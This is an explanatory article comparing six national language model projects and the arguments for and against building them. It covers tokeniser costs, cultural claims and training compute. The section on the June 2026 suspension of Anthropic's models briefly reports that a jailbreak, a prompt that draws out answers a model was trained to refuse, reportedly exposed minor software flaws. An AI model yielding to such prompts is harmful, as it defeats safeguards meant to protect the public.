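# National language models: Falcon, Mistral, SEA-LION, GPT-SW3, Apertus and Sarvam

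## What national language models are and how six of them were built

A national language model is a large language model that a state funds, or that its makers or government present as the country's own. Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. This lets them answer questions, translate text and write software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. American and Chinese companies make the most capable models. Since 2023, public institutes and companies in many other countries have built their own, mostly to serve their languages better and to depend less on foreign suppliers. Governments often call the wider goal sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build, run and control its own AI.

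This movement includes Falcon in the United Arab Emirates, GPT-SW3 in Sweden, SEA-LION in Singapore, Apertus in Switzerland, Sarvam's models in India and Mistral's in France, but they differ considerably. The first Falcon models were trained mostly on English text, SEA-LION's builders replaced their own model with an American one within a year, and Mistral is a private company with investors on three continents.

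### What counts as a national model

National language models have no agreed definition. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) found none in the academic literature, so they examined how people use the term in policy reports, industry memos, interviews and government programmes. They arrived at three conditions. First, a domestic company or institution develops the model, typically in line with national AI plans or with public money. Second, the training data comes from local sources, or the developers select it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. Third, the developers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mostly English-centred models.

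These conditions don't require the computers to be in the country, although Chae and colleagues found that people who use the term usually have local infrastructure in mind too. They also allow a model to be derived from a foreign one. The same researchers count Thailand's Typhoon-Llama3 and Sweden's Nordic-Llama3 as clear cases, and both are based on Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta.

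In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, instead say that a government "builds" a model when it has strategic ownership and control over the model's development. A ministry, a public laboratory or a private firm over which the state has enough leverage can do the work. They consider local data desirable but not essential. The six projects differ most on local data.

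### Pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model consists of parameters, also called weights: numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output. Pretraining sets them, and it is the first and costliest stage. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the token that actually came next would have been more probable. In symbols, for a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T, developers minimise the loss

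L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives high probability to what people really wrote. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers then fine-tune it, a much shorter round of training on selected examples, such as questions with good answers, that shapes how it responds. Many also add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, gets feedback and becomes more likely to use the approaches that worked.

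Continued pretraining lies between the two. Developers take an existing model, the base model, and keep training it to predict the next token on new text, such as text in a local language. *Jais 3* (2026) describes how a team from Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the chip company Cerebras and the Emirati firm Inception adapted six models of up to 375 billion parameters to Arabic. They started from K2 Horizon, a family of models from the same university.

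A model trained only on Arabic for long enough gets worse at everything else, a problem called forgetting. The Jais team therefore mixed some of K2 Horizon's earlier training data back in at every stage. They cite Swallow, a Japanese project whose model kept improving in Japanese through 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining while its English scores fell. Text in the local language can also be in short supply. Arabic web text and literature made up only about 19% of the mixture in *Jais 3*, and text that other models had translated or generated made up about 38%. Developers also inherit the base model's tokeniser, which may split the local language into many small pieces, so some projects extend its vocabulary before they start training.

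A country can train a model from scratch, starting from random weights, or adapt an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. Training from scratch gives a government control over every aspect of the system, Lu and colleagues write, but the demands on data, computing, energy and talent can be prohibitive. Adapting costs far less and still gives the government full control of the adapted weights. However, the government won't fully know how the base model was made, since most companies that publish weights don't disclose the details of training.

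The base need not be foreign, as Jais 3 shows, and the same goes for Falcon's Arabic models.

### Falcon: the United Arab Emirates

Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, which carries out applied research for a government body, the Advanced Technology Research Council. TII began writing the software in August 2022 and started training that December. In 2023 it released three models, all trained from scratch, which *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) documents in detail. TII trained Falcon-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion tokens, Falcon-40B on 1 trillion, and Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion. For Falcon-180B it used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud service. The two smaller models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Falcon-180B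 has a responsible-use licence with conditions.

These models contained very little that was Emirati. English web pages supplied 76% of the training text, and web pages in European languages another 8%. Books, online conversations, code and technical writing made up the rest. Almazrouei and colleagues list no Arabic corpus. They explain that they took a conservative approach to other languages. They mainly wanted to show that web text, if filtered hard enough, could train a strong model without much hand-picked material. Falcon met the first and third of Chae's conditions for a national model from the start, but it plainly did not meet the condition on local data.

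In 2025, TII released Falcon Arabic, which Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version Of Its Falcon LLM* describes as the first Arabic edition of the series. TII made it by adapting Falcon3-7B, one of its later models. Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, report that they used only native Arabic data to capture the culture along with the language. The Jais team made the opposite choice a year later.

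TII introduced a new design, Falcon-H1, the same year. Most language models are Transformers, which rely mainly on attention, a mechanism that compares each token with those before it. Attention is precise, but doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. State-space models instead carry forward a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to length, but they are less precise. Falcon-H1 runs both mechanisms in parallel in every layer and combines their outputs. In trials on a model of about 1.2 billion parameters, TII's engineers divided each layer's capacity into eighths and found that attention needed only one of them, as they report in *Falcon-H1* (2025). The family runs from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters and now covers 18 languages, including Arabic. The smallest model was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and the largest on about 18 trillion. TII's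 *Falcon H1 7B Base* page lists the licence as the institute's own Falcon-LLM License.

Falcon-H1-Arabic followed on 5 January 2026, at 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2026) describes continued training on about 300 billion tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and other multilingual content, with far more dialect text than before. In October 2026 TII released Falcon-Emirati, a model of 7 billion parameters for the Emirati dialect. It builds on Falcon-H1-Arabic, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Its training text combines original Emirati content, formal Arabic writing about Emirati culture and heritage, and synthetic dialect data. The project took three years to move from English web pages to the Emirati dialect, and at each step after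 2023 TII built on its own base model.

### GPT-SW3: Sweden

GPT-SW3 predates most discussion of sovereign AI and is now mainly of historical interest. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, developed it with the state research institute RISE and a Swedish academic research programme. They first trained a model of 3.5 billion parameters on Swedish alone. They then trained a family of models ranging from 126 million to 40 billion parameters, all from scratch on the Berzelius supercomputer in Linköping. AI Sweden released the family to Nordic researchers in December 2022 and later to everyone, under its own licence.

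Unlike Falcon's, GPT-SW3's training text was local, with Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Icelandic alongside English and program code. The models were trained on about 320 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the number used for Falcon-180B a year later. That is probably close to the most anyone could have hoped to collect at the time for a group of languages with fewer than 30 million speakers.

AI Sweden then changed its method. In 2024 it took the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and continued its pretraining on about 227 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, using a Dell supercomputer in Texas. Only the Scandinavian text remained from the original plan. Chae and colleagues, who call the model Nordic-Llama3, still class it as sovereign, which is a broad use of the term.

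### SEA-LION: Singapore

SEA-LION stands for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, runs the project with government money. In December 2023 Singapore announced S$70 million for a wider programme of language models that includes SEA-LION. The project serves a region more than a nation, and its languages include Filipino, Burmese, Lao, Khmer and Tamil. Lu and colleagues note that many global models cover these languages poorly.

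The first version of SEA-LION, also from December 2023, was trained from scratch on about 980 billion tokens in eleven languages. It came in two sizes, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and used a tokeniser that AI Singapore had designed for Southeast Asia. Its MIT licence allowed almost any use.

That was the last version AI Singapore trained from scratch. In mid-2024 it switched to Llama 3, which it pretrained further on Southeast Asian text. Version 3 used Google's Gemma 2 as a base in late 2024, and soon afterwards Llama 3.1 as well, with about 200 billion tokens of further training. Version 4, based on Gemma 3, came out in August 2025, and in November AI Singapore added an edition based on Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Llama and Gemma editions are subject to Meta's and Google's licence terms.

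One can read this as a retreat or as a sensible refusal to depend on any one supplier. According to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, SEA-LION's developers have since used another national model as a base, independently adapting Apertus to several Southeast Asian languages.

### Apertus: Switzerland

Apertus, Latin for "open", is the clearest example of a public model built from scratch. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The telecommunications company Swisscom is a partner. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS announced the release on 2 September 2025 (*Apertus*, 2025), and Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues give the technical account in *Apertus* (2025).

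Apertus comes in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips. About 40% of that text is in languages other than English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues count 1,811 languages in pretraining, while the project's web page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, gives "1000+". 1,811 is the better figure to use, though most of those languages can have contributed only a tiny share of the text. Fine-tuning covered 149 languages.

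Apertus stands out for its treatment of data. The Swiss team released the weights, training code, intermediate versions and the scripts that rebuild the training data under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone can therefore check what the model was trained on, which is impossible with most open-weight models. The team also respected the wishes of website owners, many of whom use a file named robots.txt to tell AI companies' automated collectors to stay away. It applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to older copies of the web as well, so the pages of a publisher that first objected in 2024 would also be removed from a 2018 snapshot.

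Apertus's training method also limits copying. In ordinary pretraining, every token counts towards the loss, and a model trained on a passage often enough can learn to reproduce it word for word. Apertus uses a variant of the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss by a fixed rule. The model never learns those tokens from that passage, so it has to predict them without having memorised them there. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of texts that appeared 128 times in training.

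Surprisingly little of Apertus's training data is specifically Swiss. The team wrote fine-tuning examples in Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages, and a set of test questions about Switzerland. But it also lists possible Swiss data sets in an appendix to its report and notes that it did not use them in pretraining. Apertus is a national model mainly because of who made it, the rules they followed and whose computer they used.

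Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. According to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, which runs the model for users abroad, it continues the first version's pretraining with 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Apertus can now accept images and, experimentally, speech. It has an optional mode for reasoning before it answers, and it handles about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) quote Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, who says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", meaning the most capable models. Swissinfo reports that version 2.0 is due in 2027.

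### Sarvam: India

Sarvam AI moved from a foreign base model to models of its own, the opposite of what Singapore and Sweden did. It is a private start-up in Bengaluru, founded in 2023, and its early backers included American venture capital firms. Sarvam-1, released in October 2024, was a small model with 2 billion parameters, trained from scratch for ten Indian languages and English.

In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam to build a national model under the IndiaAI Mission, a state programme that pays for computing power and research. The company was to get the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. But its next model, the 24-billion-parameter Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, was built on Mistral Small, an open-weight model from France. Sarvam did no pretraining for it. The company fine-tuned Mistral Small on Indian languages, mathematics and programming, added reinforcement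 learning, and published the result under the Apache 2.0 licence.

In February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi, Sarvam presented the models that the mission had paid for. It trained both from scratch, the 30-billion-parameter model on about 16 trillion tokens and the 105-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so need much less computation to run than their size implies. They cover the 22 languages that India's constitution lists. Sarvam released the weights in March under Apache 2.0. Of the six projects, Sarvam's now comes closest to meeting all three of Chae's conditions at a large scale.

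### Mistral: France, with reservations

Mistral is the borderline case among the six because no ministry commissioned its first model and it sells its products worldwide, like other technology companies. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded the company in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. It released that first model, Mistral 7B, in autumn 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence.

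Mistral's founders and headquarters are French, but its capital comes from several countries. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes as the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity. Other participants include the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the Dutch machine-maker ASML, and the American investors Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, Salesforce Ventures and funds managed by BlackRock. Mistral did not publish shareholdings with this list, so it doesn't show who controls the company.

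Chae and colleagues nevertheless count Mistral as sovereign. They cite its stated mission of European technological autonomy, its testing of models in French, German and Spanish, and its name, which is that of a wind in southern France. The name is weak evidence, and the tests, though better, show which languages Mistral cares about without showing what its models were trained on. Mistral has published almost nothing about its training data, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite Mistral 7B among the models that are open only in their weights. The stronger argument is that at least two governments treat the company as theirs. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration. Lu and colleagues report that the system is to run in European data centres under a board of European nationals.

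Mistral Large 4 strengthens the claim. It has 1 trillion parameters, far more than any other model from the six projects. Mistral showed a preview to selected partners on 6 October 2026, trained it for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, and released the weights on 29 October. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company trained it on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France, which its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Mistral's capital is not French, but the computing for this model was, whereas Falcon-180B ran on Amazon's machines and Sweden's Llama ran in Texas.

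The table sets the six side by side; "B" stands for billion and "T" for trillion.

| Model | Builder | First release | Recent models | Training text (tokens) | Method | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | TII, Abu Dhabi (state) | 2023 | H1-Arabic, 3–34B (Jan 2026); Emirati, 7B (Oct 2026) | Up to 18T for H1; 300B more for H1-Arabic | From scratch, then adapted from own base | Apache 2.0 at first; TII's own for H1 |
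| GPT-SW3 | AI Sweden (national centre) | 2022 | Up to 40B; then an 8B model on Llama 3 (2024) | 320B; 227B for the Llama model | From scratch, then foreign base | AI Sweden's own; Meta's for the Llama model |
| SEA-LION | AI Singapore (state-funded) | Dec 2023 | Version 4 on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 (2025); also an Apertus edition | 980B for version 1; about 200B more for version 3 | From scratch, then foreign bases | MIT at first; base model's terms for Llama and Gemma editions |
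| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS (public) | Sept 2025 | 1.5, 8B and 70B (July 2026) | 15T; then 4T (8B) and 2T (70B) more | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
| Sarvam | Sarvam AI (private, state-supported) | 2024 (Sarvam-1) | 30B and 105B (Feb 2026) | 16T and 12T | Foreign base in 2025; from scratch in 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI (private) | 2023 | Large 4, 1T parameters (Oct 2026) | Undisclosed | From scratch | Apache 2.0 for Mistral 7B; open weights for Large 4 |

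## The case for building: language, culture and control

Supporters of national models argue mainly that foreign models serve many languages poorly and at a higher price, that they carry another society's assumptions, and that a foreign government can cut off access to them. These problems call for different remedies. A government worried only about the price of processing Hindi may need only a better tokeniser, while one that fears losing its supplier needs model weights on machines it controls.

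### Language: why a sentence can cost more in Hindi than in English

A model trained mostly on English text tends to make more mistakes in other languages because it has seen fewer facts, idioms and arguments in them. This can affect even widely spoken languages. Gordon (2026), in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*, puts Korean and Cantonese at around 80 million speakers each and Indonesian at more than 200 million, yet none of them has as much text as English or Mandarin. Pak-Sun Ting, whose company Votee AI makes a Cantonese model in Hong Kong, told Gordon that education, health care and the police use Cantonese, and that AI that doesn't cover them is "essentially useless".

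Language also affects cost, through the tokeniser. Developers usually build one with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A program finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text and adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new unit. It repeats this with the enlarged vocabulary until there are, say, 100,000 entries. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens, while few Hindi letter combinations are frequent enough to be added. Hindi also starts at a disadvantage, because an English letter takes one byte and a letter in Devanagari, the Hindi script, takes three.

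Tokeniser fertility measures the result. It is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words.

A fertility of 1 means every word is a single token. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages, using both the tokeniser from its earlier GPT-4 models and the new one. The greeting has about 17 words in both English and Hindi, so the two are easy to compare.

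| | Older tokeniser | Newer tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi greeting, tokens | 90 | 31 |
| English greeting, tokens | 27 | 24 |
| Hindi fertility | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| English fertility | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Hindi tokens for each English token | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Hindi words that fit into 128,000 tokens | about 24,000 | about 70,000 |

Providers charge by the token, so at the same rate the Hindi greeting cost 3.3 times as much as the English one under the older tokeniser and 1.3 times as much under the newer one. A model writes one token at a time, so at 50 tokens a second the Hindi greeting takes 1.8 seconds with the older tokeniser and 0.6 with the newer. The last row concerns how much text a model can take in at once, which for GPT-4o was 128,000 tokens. That would have been a short Hindi book with the older tokeniser and is a fairly long one with the newer. The computation needed for attention also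 grows steeply with length, so the same Hindi text needs roughly eight times as much of it at 90 tokens as at 31.

One greeting is a small sample, but Sarvam's figures support the same conclusion. In 2024 the company said multilingual models often needed 4 to 8 tokens per word in Indian scripts, and that its own tokeniser for Sarvam-1 needed 1.4 to 2.1.

Speakers of Indian languages paid this cost for years. But the improvement in the table came from an American company that enlarged its tokeniser's vocabulary and gave more of it to other scripts, so a foreign supplier can fix high fertility. SEA-LION's builders gave up their own tokeniser when they moved to Llama 3, which suggests that they valued a stronger base model over more efficient tokenisation.

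Supporters can answer that the foreign company decides which languages to fix. Hindi has hundreds of millions of potential customers, while Lao and Romansh do not. The language argument is therefore strongest for languages whose speakers are too few or too poor to interest a global company. Supporters can also say that cheap tokens don't guarantee good answers. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, concedes that foreign models have improved in Indian languages but argues that AI for India has to be native to those languages. He says almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language, which shows demand for AI in Indian languages but not who should supply it.

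### Culture: whose assumptions a model carries

A language model that learns to predict text also learns what usually happens in the stories, manuals and arguments in its training data. If someone asks it for advice on a quarrel with their parents, its answer will by default follow the customs that dominate that data. Fine-tuning shapes the answers further, because somebody has to choose which ones count as good.

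Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, made the best-known statement of this argument at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in 2024, when he said that sovereign AI codifies "your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line as an example of how companies sell sovereignty. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the chips on which countries train their models. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 184 government-backed projects, finds Nvidia's processors in 45% of the infrastructure projects. Huang may still be right, but the argument needs better support than the word of the main supplier.

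The models' developers make the same point more modestly. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that AI Singapore wants SEA-LION to give language models a better understanding of "diverse contexts, languages and cultures". The Apertus team wrote a Swiss AI Charter, a set of principles that draws on traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism, and used it to shape how the model answers controversial questions. The charter gives the model a national character more directly than anything in its pretraining data does.

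Calls for models that reflect "national values" can mean models that know a society well or models that repeat what its government says. In South Korea, GPT-4's answers described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan. This contradicted the South Korean government's position, and Yew and colleagues report that it spurred efforts to build Korean models. Yet Japan does claim the islands, so GPT-4's description was accurate. An answer that denied the dispute would be closer to the official line but less informative. Chatham House notes that governments that aren't democracies also want models aligned with their values, partly because they worry about what their citizens might read in foreign models' answers.

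In a keynote at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, Raghavan added an economic argument to the cultural one, warning that India could become a "digital colony". The reasoning starts from the fact that Indians use ChatGPT more than people in any other country. Their queries go abroad, foreign companies use them to improve their models, and the better models attract still more users. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," Raghavan said, comparing this to when India exported cotton and imported cloth. Huang has similarly described data as a natural resource that a country shouldn't export for others to refine and sell back.

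The comparison only partly fits, because a country can still use its text to train its own model after a foreign company has used it, while exported cotton is gone. Whether a provider trains on someone's queries depends on the contract, and large American providers generally exclude business customers' data by default. Sarvam also has a commercial interest in the argument. On the day of the speech, it announced that it had opened Token Factory, a service that gives Indian developers access to its own and global models on computers in India.

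Yew and colleagues make the sharpest objection to the whole argument. They say that the duty to preserve languages and cultures can serve as cover for extractive data work. Companies need people to write, rank and label text in each language, and usually hire them by the task through outside platforms. One such platform, Scale AI, paid $21.55 an hour for German and $1.43 for Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. It has also shut out entire countries overnight without explanation. Some annotators report trauma from the material they had to read. Yew and colleagues suggest that when a company says it is saving a language, people will ask fewer questions about how it treats the speakers. They compare this to the oil industry in the twentieth-century Middle East, where companies and governments treated labour organisers as enemies of national progress.

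*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* also reports a counterargument from Meta's researchers, who interviewed speakers of languages with little digital text when building a translation model for 200 languages. The researchers argued that visibility online could push local institutions to take those languages more seriously and spend more on teaching them. This is a reasonable reply about the benefits, but it doesn't address pay. The pay figures, however, come from a contractor to large technology companies, and they don't show that talk of culture caused the gap. General wage differences between Germany and India surely explain much of it. The objection is still a valid warning that national ownership doesn't guarantee decent treatment, because a domestic company can hire through the same platforms at the same rates. Yew and colleagues propose tracing data to its final uses so that a community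 can see whether it benefits, and supporters who sincerely care about culture have no reason to oppose this.

### Control: the suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered an American company to stop serving foreigners. For years before that, the control argument for national models had rested on the possibility of such an order.

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was closely related to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to a limited group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fable 5 had extra safeguards so that everyone could use it. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the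 United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, explains that the company could not practically apply a nationality rule to a shared cloud service, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. By several accounts, the directive was the first export control on specific AI models, as opposed to chips.

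Anthropic and the Trump administration disagree about what led to the export controls. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. The company said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cites press reports that Amazon had flagged the jailbreak and that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

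The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, which the company released in late June to only a small set of approved customers.

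### How governments and model makers reacted

The reaction to Anthropic halting access to its top AI models was fast and loud, especially in Europe. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister delegate for Europe, said that Europe could not remain a market for technologies that others design, fund and control. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) collected similar statements from across the political spectrum. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug it. Jordan Bardella, who leads the far-right National Rally, called for more support for Mistral. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country's own AI capability was the central question for national security, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

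The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, drew the most detailed conclusions in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It declared that the "kill switch", long a talking point, had become real. It recalled that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. The Council added that hosting an American service in a French data centre would not prevent a cut-off. It wants France and Europe to develop their own frontier models.

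*Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that the debate in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, led to a proposal for an annual fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion). Others in India recommended using open-source and Chinese models instead, which would make the country less dependent on the United States without building an Indian model.

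The official response was more measured than the speeches. The European Commission said the episode illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, but also asked that such measures not discriminate against partners. According to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*, EU leaders had no plans to confront President Trump about it at the G7 summit that week.

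The makers of national models saw an opportunity. Arthur Mensch of Mistral had warned in 2025 that a country needs to be able to turn its AI on and off itself, and that "you don't want to leave it to another country". Mistral's new marketing chief thanked Anthropic and the US government for making the company's case. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, wrote that "you should not confuse access with ownership" (Business Today, *Don't confuse access with ownership*, 2026). Mensch also admitted that Mistral did not yet have the best language models.

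### What the suspension proves

The suspension proves that one government can withdraw a leading model worldwide within hours, but the conclusion that each country should build its own needs further argument.

Customers lost only the two most capable Claude models, so a ministry that relied on an older one would have been unaffected. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the order was not aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. They then turned to export law, the strongest tool immediately available, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. The French Council reads the order as a deliberate extension of American policy to contain rivals. Christakis has the better evidence on intent, since American users lost the models too. But the supporters' argument doesn't depend on hostile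 intent, because a hospital that loses a tool is harmed whatever Washington intended.

The bigger gap concerns open weights. Anyone running a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines would have kept it throughout, whether it came from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral or the Swiss universities. An export order can stop a company from serving customers or publishing its next model, but it can't delete copies already abroad. Having the weights protected users in June. Most governments seem to have understood this. CNAS finds that they mostly define sovereignty over models as the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home, and less as building it alone.

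Domestic origin doesn't provide the same protection. If a national model runs only as a hosted service, its own government can shut it down, as Americans found out with Fable 5. None of the six projects offered a substitute for Fable 5's exceptional ability to find and repair software flaws. A national model below the frontier can keep ordinary services running, but it can't replace a frontier model.

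A more careful version of the argument still holds. Foreign companies may stop publishing weights, or their governments may stop them, and a country with no experience of training models would then be stuck with ageing copies. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on an expert workshop held during the suspension, expects countries to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails. It counts modified foreign open-source models as domestic capacity. On this view a national model is insurance against losing the foreign supply of open weights, and its value depends on how likely that loss is. The June 2026 order is little evidence of that likelihood, because it concerned models whose weights Anthropic had never released.

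### Confidential data, local skills and public openness

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data, even if they store it abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about this among American allies, citing a Canadian government white paper of November 2025. This law is a good reason not to send tax records or patient files to an American service. But an open-weight model from any country would be enough here too, provided that the government or a domestic company runs it.

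The argument from skills does favour building. Engineers learn to pretrain a model by pretraining one, and a country that only adapts foreign models won't have people who can do it. The French Council complains that, apart from a few companies such as Mistral and AMI Labs, France offers very few jobs in designing or even evaluating frontier models, so talented people leave. Training from scratch at a modest scale, as the Swiss universities did, gives them a reason to stay.

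Finally, a publicly funded model can be open to inspection. Researchers can search Apertus's training data for bias, private information or copied text. But not all national models are open. Mistral keeps its training data secret, while the American non-profit Ai2 publishes the data for its OLMo models. Openness is therefore a reason to build models as the Swiss did, in any country.

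## The case against building, and the proposals to adapt or pool

Sceptics argue that governments can get most of what they want for far less money, and that the spending won't make them independent anyway. Few say that a country should never train a language model. Drayson (2026) writes in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* that pretraining a frontier model from scratch is out of reach for most nations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that public money may go into systems that duplicate each other or stand idle. Their report comes from the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both, though both say that donations don't influence their findings. Even Lu and colleagues, several of whom built national models, advise governments that are short of money or experts to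 adapt an existing model.

### What training costs

Researchers estimate the computation that training takes with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, because the others do no work on that token.

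| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | about 10B | 12T | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-180B | 180B | 3.5T | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 38 × 10²⁴ |

The leading American companies don't publish the figures needed to apply the rule to their best models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 500 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 80 times as many as Apertus 70B. The best models of late 2026 probably took more.

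By this count, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took less computation than Falcon-180B, yet it came close to the best models of its time. DeepSeek's engineers had written unusually efficient training software, which Lu and colleagues say can double what a team gets from its chips. A national project could in principle match this result, but nobody sells such software ready-made for the largest models, and few people know how to write it.

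The comparison is similar for chip time. India's government has sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 AI projects, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for one hour. Meta used 39.3 million on the Llama 3.1 family in 2024, according to Drayson. The comparison is rough because Meta's chips were all Nvidia H100s, while India's may be of several types. India's total also seems to leave out Sarvam's allocation, since 4,096 chips running for six months would alone come to about 18 million GPU-hours. Adding those would bring India's total to about 27 million, still well below Meta's figure from two years earlier.

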